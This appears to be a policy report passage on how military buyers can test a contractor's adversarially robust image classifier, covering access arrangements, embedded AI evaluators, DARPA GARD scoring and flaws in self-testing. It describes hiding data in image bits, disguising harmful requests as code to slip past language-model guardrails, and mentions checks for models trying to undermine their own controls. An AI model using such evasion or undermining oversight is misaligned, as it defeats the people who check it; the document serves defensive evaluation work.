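A contractor has good reason to worry about this interface, because gradients reveal a model much faster than scores do. The simplest possible model multiplies each number in the image by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient of its score is the list of weights, so one query reveals the whole model. With scores alone, copying it would take roughly one query per number, or about 268,000 for a color image of 299 by 299 pixels. A real classifier has many layers and would be harder to copy either way.

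The contractor might want to cap the number of queries, but a cap low enough to prevent copying might also prevent the test. An attack that takes 1,000 steps and averages ten random draws at each step uses 10,000 gradients per image, or 10 million for a test set of 1,000 images.

#### Letting the contractor run the attack

If the contractor runs the testers' code on its own computers, it can send back only the altered images and the labels they received. But the code could hide secrets in the images by storing information in the last binary digit of every color value, a change too small to see. At about 268,000 values per image, 1,000 images could hold around 34 megabytes, easily enough for the filter's source code. A careful contractor would therefore read the attack code before running it, and would learn the testers' methods.

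Slow debugging is probably a bigger problem than leaks. Adaptive attacks often fail at first because of a flaw in the attack, as Carlini and Wagner found when they had to replace their loss function to beat one detector. If the contractor needs a working day to review and run each attempt, 30 attempts will take six weeks. Testers using their own machine could make 30 attempts in an afternoon if the attack ran quickly.

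If the contractor reports that an attack succeeded, the Army can verify this by running the altered image through a sealed unit. It can't check a reported failure this way. The defense may be strong, the attack code may be faulty, or the contractor may have run it on the wrong model. Testers could include an undefended model in every run, on which the attack should succeed. This would expose faulty attack code, but it wouldn't stop a contractor determined to cheat.

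#### Escrow

Testers can't use a copy held in escrow while it stays locked away. Escrow is useful mainly for securing access later, because the parties can agree that the third party will release the code if, for example, the contractor goes out of business or the classifier fails in the field. Somebody should build the system from the deposited files at the start and compare it with the delivered unit. Otherwise the Army might open the deposit years later and find that it's missing a software library.

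For the Army's classifier, an enclave looks like the best compromise. It allows every attack on the list and gives the contractor a specific place and group of people to inspect. If the contractor refuses to let the weights leave its building, a gradient interface is a reasonable second choice, provided testers can see the filter's output.

### Terms that AI companies give civilian evaluators

The closest parallel to the Army's problem dates from 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute attack the safeguards that keep people from misusing their models. By the companies' own accounts, these government testers received non-public information about how the safeguards worked and versions of the models with protections removed. Anthropic also gave them scores from the classifiers that screen conversations.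 These disclosures correspond to the description of the defense, the copy of the model without it, and the attack detector's scores in the Army's disclosure package.

Later arrangements put evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. Six METR employees now have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

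Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It left METR's main conclusions about risk alone but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

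METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, drew on a private version of the company's August risk report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. People who read only the public version can't fully check that judgment, and an Army official who sees only the results from a sealed unit has much the same problem.

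Evaluators can also learn a lot without unlimited access. For a review of an earlier report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The Army's testers could similarly send the contractor written questions about the filter before they get the code, then check the answers against the code when they have it.

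OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16, 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cool-off periods. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

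OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise.

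Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential term. A defense test report could easily include such an explanation, stating what the testers received, what they asked for but didn't get, and whether seeing the rest might change their conclusion. None of this needs to reveal how the filter works.

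#### What doesn't carry over to defense contracts

Other civilian terms suit the Army less well. The companies redact reports to keep secrets from the public and competitors, but in a defense purchase, the report's main readers are the officials who decide whether to accept the system, and they need to see everything. If a contract copied Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information, the contractor could remove the description of the panel that beat its filter. A better term would let the contractor request redactions only in copies that leave the government.

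The civilian arrangements are also voluntary. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued a month before the October announcement that METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company can't revoke. By contrast, a contractor that has agreed in writing to deliver the filter can't withdraw halfway through the test without breaching the contract. As a customer, the Army can also refuse to pay or choose another supplier.

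Independence is harder to arrange for defense testing partly because a support firm in the defense industry may belong to a corporate group that sells a product similar to the vendor's, whereas METR doesn't sell a competing model. Anthropic expects its evaluators not to hold equity in the company, which guards against evaluators who are too friendly to the vendor, but a defense contractor worries at least as much about hostile ones. The DFARS rules on affiliation address this problem more directly than the civilian terms do.

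Evaluators inside AI companies also study different things than the Army's testers do, mainly how models behave and how well the company supervises them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise earlier in development or that depend on the company's procedures. An attack on a fielded image classifier depends mostly on the finished product, so the Army can learn most of what it needs without placing anyone in the contractor's offices. Beyond the product itself, the Army mainly needs the training records and checkpoints, which the contractor can deliver.

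### When the contractor withholds a part

Even with all these options, a contractor may refuse to disclose one component. Suppose the Army's contractor delivers the weights, the training records and the resizing range but keeps the filter's code secret. The Army requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% against printed panels of up to one square meter. Its testers build an imitation of the filter, use it to design panels, try them on a sealed unit and measure 70%. They also attack the model without the filter and measure 48%.

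Nobody outside the company knows what testers with the real filter would find. This example assumes they would measure 66% if the filter is strong and 50% if it is weak. The Army could label the 70% result by access level, score the classifier without the filter, require disclosure before acceptance, or reject the product. The table shows the outcome of each choice.

| Option | Decision if the filter is strong (66%) | Decision if the filter is weak (50%) |
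|---|---|---|
| Label the 70% result by access level and accept it | Accept | Accept by mistake |
| Score the classifier without the filter (48%) | Refuse by mistake | Refuse |
| Require disclosure, then test again | Accept after a delay | Refuse after a delay |
| Reject the classifier outright | Refuse by mistake | Refuse |

#### Labeling the result

Labeling a result with what the testers knew takes almost no effort. For example, the report might give the result as "70%, with the weights and resizing range known and the filter withheld". DARPA's comparison of access levels in SABER could eventually show how much to discount such a figure.

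People drop access-level labels when they copy scores into a briefing. If one bidder withholds details of its defense and scores 70%, while another discloses everything and scores 61%, a slide showing only those scores makes the first bidder look better, even though its true figure might be 50%. Future bidders would learn that disclosure lowers their scores. A program office that uses labels should therefore refuse to rank results from different access levels together.

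#### Scoring the system without the hidden component

Under this option, the contractor gets no credit for protection that testers can't examine. It works for filters and attack detectors, which testers can remove if they have the rest of the system, but not for secret weights, because removing those would leave nothing to test.

The model's worst-case accuracy is a lower bound on the complete system's if the filter always turns a permitted image into another permitted image, so that D(g(x′), x) ≤ ε whenever D(x′, x) ≤ ε. In that case, if a permitted image x′ fools the complete system, then g(x′) is a permitted image that fools the model on its own.

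Real filters may not meet the condition. The diffusion filters that Yuezhang and Wei tested, for example, moved attacked images further from the originals. The 48% figure also depends on how good the testers' attack was. It is a useful cautious estimate, but the Army shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

The figure could also be too low. If the contractor trained the model on filtered images, the model may do badly on unfiltered ones even when nobody attacks it. Testers should therefore also measure accuracy on clean images without the filter. If it dropped from 92% to 81%, the missing filter would account for some of the low robust score.

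The main drawback of this option is the risk of rejecting a good product, but the contractor can avoid that by disclosing the filter. If the filter is strong, disclosure would raise the official score from 48% to 66%, above the requirement. Under the labeling option, the contractor would gain nothing by disclosing.

#### Requiring disclosure before acceptance

Only this option leads to the right decision in both columns of the table. The contract has to include it from the start, as a condition that the Army won't accept the classifier until testers have received the filter and attacked it. The standard remedy for missing information may be too weak. DoD lets contracting officers withhold 10% of the price for late or deficient technical data, but this may not cover the filter's source code, which counts as software. The program office would do better to write its own remedy.

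Disclosure costs money and time. Suppose the contractor charges $400,000 for the filter, as in the earlier example, and the Army puts the cost of a three-month delay at $800,000. If the Army skips disclosure and the filter turns out to be weak, replacing it on every drone will cost $6 million. Let q be the probability that the filter is strong. Accepting now has an expected cost of

(1 − q) × $6 million,

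which is more than the $1.2 million cost of disclosure unless q is above 80%. A sealed-unit test by people who don't know the filter seldom justifies that much confidence. The calculation assumes that informed testers would always detect a weak filter. If they might miss it, disclosure is worth less. It also ignores any harm to soldiers from a fooled classifier, which would make disclosure worth more.

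#### Rejecting the classifier

Rejecting the new classifier is simple and shows other vendors that the Army is serious. The Army loses little by rejecting it if another bidder has disclosed everything and scored 61%. But if there is no other bidder and soldiers are using an older classifier with a robust accuracy of 5%, rejection would leave them with the worse tool, since the new one scored 48% even with its filter removed.

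The decision should also depend on what the classifier is used for. The Army might reasonably accept more uncertainty if an analyst checks every label before anyone acts. But if the labels help a weapon choose its targets, the Army has good reason to reject the classifier when it contains a secret component that nobody in the government has attacked.

The Army could also accept the classifier for limited use while it negotiates. It might put the classifier on 20 drones for six months, use it only on images that an analyst will check, and have the contractor place the filter's code in escrow. The Army's testers would get the code if the contractor missed the disclosure deadline or if one of the drones came down in enemy territory. After a crash, the enemy might be studying the filter too, and the testers would need to find its weaknesses first.

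## When contractors test their own defenses

Even if the Army never gets the classifier's code, it will probably have the contractor's own test report. Under the Defense Department's AI testing manual, testers should evaluate a developer's performance results, so the report may affect the decision to accept the classifier.

Contractors usually test first because their engineers have the code, know how to run it and can begin months before the Army receives a copy. They also need results while they can still change the design, and they can test without disclosing trade secrets outside the company.

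### Why self-testing misleads

A contractor has a financial reason to hope its attacks fail, since a serious weakness could delay payment or lose the sale. This can distort the results even if everybody is honest. If an attack lowers a classifier's robust accuracy to 30%, the engineers will probably check whether the attack broke the rules or used the wrong settings. If the attack leaves accuracy at 75%, they have less reason to look for a mistake. Mistakes that make the defense look strong are therefore more likely to reach the final report.

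Attachment to the design has a similar effect. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that people who have worked hard on a defense can easily assume it is robust, especially when standard attacks fail. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool" and ask developers to try as hard as they can to defeat their own work. They add that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable error in applying them, as happened with SABRE.

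Developers may also stop testing once the known attacks fail. DARPA (2021) observed that developers often believe a defense will work against a wide range of attacks, then discover that even minor variations defeat it. Testing with an adaptive attack doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already done so.

### How DARPA separated builders from evaluators

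DARPA tried to avoid these problems in GARD, the program that produced the shared attack tools mentioned earlier. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* attributed the brittleness of existing defenses to weak testing methods and a focus on individual attacks.

DARPA's 2019 solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, called for several teams to develop theory and defenses and one to build a testbed, a shared set of software for running attacks and measuring the results. To avoid conflicts of interest and get objective results, DARPA did not allow a company it chose to build defenses to also work on the testbed. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios and run the evaluations, and every team had to deliver its source code and representative input data.

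These rules addressed incentives and access, but they did less to ensure strong attacks. DARPA planned to rely only on published attacks and told the teams not to invent new ones. The testbed team could adapt a published attack to a scenario, for example by making it work in the physical world, but the solicitation didn't call for a new attack on each defense. The evaluators may have gone further in practice, since the testbed's documentation, Armory's *Scenarios*, lists adaptive attacks among those they would run.

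#### The figure of merit

DARPA scored a defense by the share of lost accuracy that it restored:

(M − P) / (N − P)

N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defense, P is its accuracy under attack without the defense, and M is its accuracy under attack with the defense. A score of 1 means the defense restored all the accuracy lost to the attack, and 0 means it made no difference. A negative score means the defense lowered accuracy under attack even further.

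Suppose the Army's model correctly labels 90% of ordinary images but only 10% of images altered by an attack designed against the undefended model. The contractor runs the same altered images through the defended model, which labels 80% correctly, for a score of (80 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.875. Government testers then design an attack against the defense itself, and accuracy falls to 20%, for a score of (20 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.125. The contractor's score measures only how well the defense stops an attack that was not designed against it.

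DARPA warned that people could game a related measure, N − M, by combining a weak attack with a weak defense. For example, if N is 90%, and a weak attack leaves the undefended model at 88% and a model with a useless defense at 87%, N − M is only 3 points, which looks excellent. The figure of merit is negative in this case, at (87 − 88)/(90 − 88) = −0.5, so the weak defense is easy to spot. But the figure of merit doesn't reveal when an attack is strong against the undefended model and weak against the defended one, which is how the contractor got 0.875.

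A second score, (M − P)/(B − P), compares the new defense with an established one, such as adversarial training, whose accuracy under attack is B. If B is 50%, the score is 1.75 under the contractor's attack and 0.25 under the testers' attack. DARPA's first-phase goals for images were more than 0.3 on the figure of merit and more than 1.3 on the second score. The defense would meet both goals under the contractor's attack but neither under the testers' attack.

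### What GARD's testbed reported

No scores from the official evaluations of contractors' defenses appear to be public. Armory publishes results for simple reference defenses, which the teams could compare with their own. The table shows some of these results, with DARPA's formula applied in the last column. The model had 93% accuracy on ordinary overhead images and 92% on ordinary videos.

| Defense | Attack | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with defense | Figure of merit |
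|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, overhead images | One faint pattern added to every image | 6% | 40% | 0.39 |
| JPEG compression, overhead images | Patch covering up to a quarter of the image | 23% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Video compression | Very small changes to selected frames | 0% | 81% | 0.88 |
| Video compression | The same, with a limit almost four times as large | 0% | 23% | 0.25 |
| Video compression | Pattern in a border around the frame | 0% | 3% | 0.03 |

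A contractor selling video compression as a defense could truthfully report 0.88, which is above DARPA's second-phase goal of 0.7, and leave out the border attack. The video tests used only 100 clips, but the gap between 81% and 3% is too large to be due to chance.

The 40% figure for overhead images also calls for caution, because Armory's researchers designed that attack on the undefended model and then ran the altered images through the defended one. An attack designed with the compression in mind might have done much better.

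Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* covers simulated driving and overhead scenes. In one set of overhead scenes, the stronger of two patch attacks lowered an undefended detector's mean average precision from 0.65 to 0.05, and the weaker one lowered it to 0.43. With JPEG compression as a defense, the table gives a result only for the weaker attack, 0.40. According to a note, the other result is missing because the compression code wasn't fully differentiable. Backward pass differentiable approximation was designed to get around this kind of problem. If a contractor's report had the same gap without the note, a reader who saw the 0.40 might not realize that nobody had tried the stronger attack on the defended detector.

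GARD contractors Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published the source code and model weights of their submissions, so anyone can independently check the defenses by attacking them. A company selling a proprietary filter probably wouldn't publish its code, but it could give the code and model weights to government testers.

### Legal limits on contractors in operational tests

For major weapons, Congress has also separated developers from testers. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, as amended through 2021, bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon program, except to the extent that the defense secretary plans for them to help operate, maintain or support the system in combat. If the contractor's engineers will install updates at a forward base during a war, they could do that job in the test, but that role wouldn't entitle them to choose which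 panels the testers put on trucks. The exception could matter a lot for AI, because vendors often maintain their own models.

The section also bars an outside firm that helped develop, produce or test a system from helping set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the operational test. The restriction doesn't apply to a firm whose only role was testing for the federal government.

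The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also may not hire a firm for advice on testing a system that the firm helped develop, produce or test. The Director can waive this ban by stating in writing that enough safeguards exist to keep the firm impartial, and the department's inspector general must review each waiver. The rule on setting criteria has no waiver.

The ban on contractor employees covers only major programs to buy weapon systems, so many AI purchases fall outside it. A classifier that labels trucks for an analyst probably wouldn't be covered if the Army bought it separately. The ban also mentions only "the contractor for the system being tested", which may leave out a subcontractor's staff. The rules on outside firms may reach smaller purchases because they refer simply to "a system". They also include work for another contractor, so they would keep the small company that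 wrote the filter from setting the criteria for its operational test.

None of these rules stops a contractor from testing its own product during development or before an acceptance test. A program office that wants the same separation in those tests has to require it in the contract.

### Conflicts among the testing office's own advisers

Congress added the limits on outside firms in 1989, when some members were concerned that the Director's advisers were assessing weapons they had helped develop. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1990) found that about 90% of the Director's budget for fiscal years 1987 to 1989, or $31.2 million, had gone to contractors. A Senate subcommittee had reported direct conflicts of interest among the private companies, and the office stopped using those companies in March 1990. It then relied only on the Institute for Defense Analyses, which doesn't build weapons.

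GAO agreed that the institute was less likely to have conflicts, but still found some possible ones. Three of the institute's consultants had worked on military programs and later assessed operational testing for the same programs. One had evaluated the need for a new helicopter for a private company. The institute knew about the consultants' earlier work but hadn't told the Director, because it saw no conflict.

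GAO also found four cases in which the institute's earlier work might have impaired its objectivity. In one, institute staff had done essentially the same tasks for an Army air defense weapon in both developmental and operational testing. GAO had no evidence that any consultant's advice was biased, but it recommended that the institute disclose possible conflicts so the Director could decide what to do about them.

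The institute had no product to sell, so these concerns came from earlier involvement with the weapons. The same could happen with the Army's classifier. A laboratory that suggested the filter's settings during development might be reluctant to find a year later that they don't work. A test report could list each tester's earlier work on the product, which would take almost no effort.

### A guardrail that read the wrong text

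A defense can also get a misleading score because the test software gives it information it wouldn't have in use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found this in August in tests of guardrails, filters that block harmful requests before they reach a language model (*0%, 45%, or 99%*, 2026).

In their attacks, another program disguised a harmful request, for instance as Python code for the model to complete. A deployed guardrail would receive the disguised version, because that is what the attacker sends. But the test software also keeps the original request so researchers can judge whether the attack worked. If the software passes the original to the guardrail by mistake, the test doesn't show whether the guardrail can detect the disguised request.

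The researchers tested the same guardrail on the same attacks twice, once with the guardrail reading what the attacker had sent and once with it reading the original, undisguised request. Against one model, requests disguised as code succeeded 57% of the time with no guardrail, 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, and 1% when it read the original request. The guardrail therefore cut the success rate by 9 points in realistic conditions and by 56 points when it had the original request. Across two models and two kinds of disguise, access to the original request made the guardrail's benefit look roughly three to six times as large.

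Stronger attacks wouldn't have revealed this fault, because a guardrail that reads the original request never receives the disguised version, however good the disguise. The tester would see repeated attacks fail and conclude that the guardrail was excellent. To find the mistake, someone has to check what text the guardrail received.

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model. They could tell them apart because the guardrail returned a fixed message whenever it blocked a request. The guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of refusals when it received the disguised text and 99% when it received the original. It accounted for none when the attacker put the request in an image, because it could process only text. Reporting only the total number of refusals would credit the guardrail with refusals that came from the model.

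The problem doesn't affect every defense. A defense that rewords the input several times and takes a majority vote cut the success rate of code attacks from 57% to about 2%, with or without the extra information. The researchers also examined several other public testing tools and the benchmark itself. They found that the mistake would be easy to make but found no other published result that it had inflated, so their study is better evidence that the mistake is a risk than that it is widespread.

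A similar mistake could affect the Army's classifier if the contractor added an attack detector. To paste a simulated panel onto a truck, the test software must know where the panel goes. If the software accidentally passed that location to the detector, the detector would find nearly every panel in the laboratory and might miss most of them in the field. The software could also give the detector the original photograph, although the detector on the drone would get a compressed one.

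### What contractor testing is good for

Contractor tests can still be useful. Engineers who find a weakness in their own filter can fix it before the Army spends money on testing. They can also run thousands of attacks that a government team with a six-week slot has no time for. Contractors' results can be accurate too, as they were for cascade adversarial training.

A contractor's report that an attack beat its own defense is especially credible, because the Army can confirm the result on a sealed unit. If the contractor's attack lowered accuracy to 45%, worst-case accuracy on those images is at most 45%, even if the contractor chose a poor attack.

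The program office could therefore ask for the contractor's most damaging result, with the images that produced it, instead of asking whether the product passed. It could also pay a bonus for each serious weakness the contractor finds and documents before delivery. This would reduce the incentive to stop testing early, although the contractor might save up easy discoveries to collect the bonuses.

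### How to make the results checkable

The Army can do more with a contractor's results if it also receives the material behind them. It has to order this material, including the attack code, in the contract.

#### Attack code and logs

The attack code shows whether the contractor designed an attack for this defense or ran a standard tool. It would have exposed the faulty line that made SABRE look strong. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons why robustness tests mislead, including unverified attack code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets. A log can reveal the last two if it records each run's exact model version, attack settings, random seeds and computing time. It should also record what each component received, which would reveal the guardrail mistake.

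A contractor's test log should include failed attacks. Carlini's website for the 2025 benchmark of AI attackers, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lets readers open the logs of both successful and unsuccessful attacks. A government tester could use such a log to tell whether an attack ran properly but failed to break the defense, or crashed before it started.

A full log also shows how the defense changed during testing. Suppose the contractor tries 40 attacks over a year, and 15 work. After each success, the engineers adjust the filter until that attack fails. The final report could truthfully state that the product resists all 40, but the engineers designed the final version with those attacks in mind. To test how it handles new attacks, the Army would need one the contractor hadn't used. The Army can't be sure a log is complete, but software that records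 every run automatically would make omissions harder.

#### Sanity checks

Some checks can reveal a faulty attack without the need to invent a better one. The table gives examples from the guide by Carlini and colleagues, with a likely explanation for each unexpected result.

| Check | Expected result | Likely problem otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Allow larger changes to the image | Accuracy keeps falling, eventually to the level of guessing | The attack is following a poor signal |
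| Double the number of attack steps | Accuracy hardly changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Compare many small steps with a single step | Many steps work better | The attack is moving in the wrong direction |
| Compare a gradient attack with one that uses only queries | The gradient attack works better on nearly every image | The defense is masking gradients |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image | Random changes work less well than the attack | The attack is hardly searching |
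| Attack a similar model without the defense | The attack succeeds | The attack code is faulty |

Suppose the contractor reports 71% robust accuracy after 20 attack steps. If accuracy is 64% after 40 steps and 57% after 80, the attack was still making progress when the contractor stopped, so 71% is too high. The Army could ask for these extra figures without seeing the filter's code.

Passing every check on Carlini and colleagues' list doesn't prove that a defense works. They say that some completely ineffective defenses would probably pass them all, and they warn against following the list without thinking about the particular defense.

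The Army can check the skill of the contractor's test team as well as the attack it ran. GARD's public tools include deliberately flawed defenses for practice, which DARPA calls "test dummies". The Army could build ten new ones and ask the team to break them. If the team broke six, that would suggest it has about a 60% chance of breaking a weak defense of similar difficulty. Under the formula given earlier, the team's failure to break the classifier would then raise the Army's confidence in it from 50% to about 71%. If the team broke only one dummy, the same failure would hardly change the Army's confidence. These figures assume that the team tries as hard to break its employer's product as it does to break the dummies.

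#### Independent reruns

Government testers can begin with the altered images the contractor saved. They pick 50 at random, run them through a delivered unit with the random seeds from the log, and compare the labels with those in the report. If the contractor had misreported one label in ten, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one misreported label. This check takes an afternoon and doesn't require the filter's code, though the delivered unit must let testers set the seed.

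Matching labels confirm that the contractor's attacks failed, but not that the attacks were strong. The testers can then run the contractor's attack code themselves, with ten times as many steps and several new starting points. If the contractor won't let the defense leave its building, the testers can run the code there after checking that the model matches the delivered version.

Government testers should save most of their time for their own attack. Suppose the contractor reported 71% accuracy under attack, and two government engineers got it down to 35% in a week. The Army would have good reason to doubt the contractor's other robustness results, including those for attacks the Army's testers had no time to repeat.
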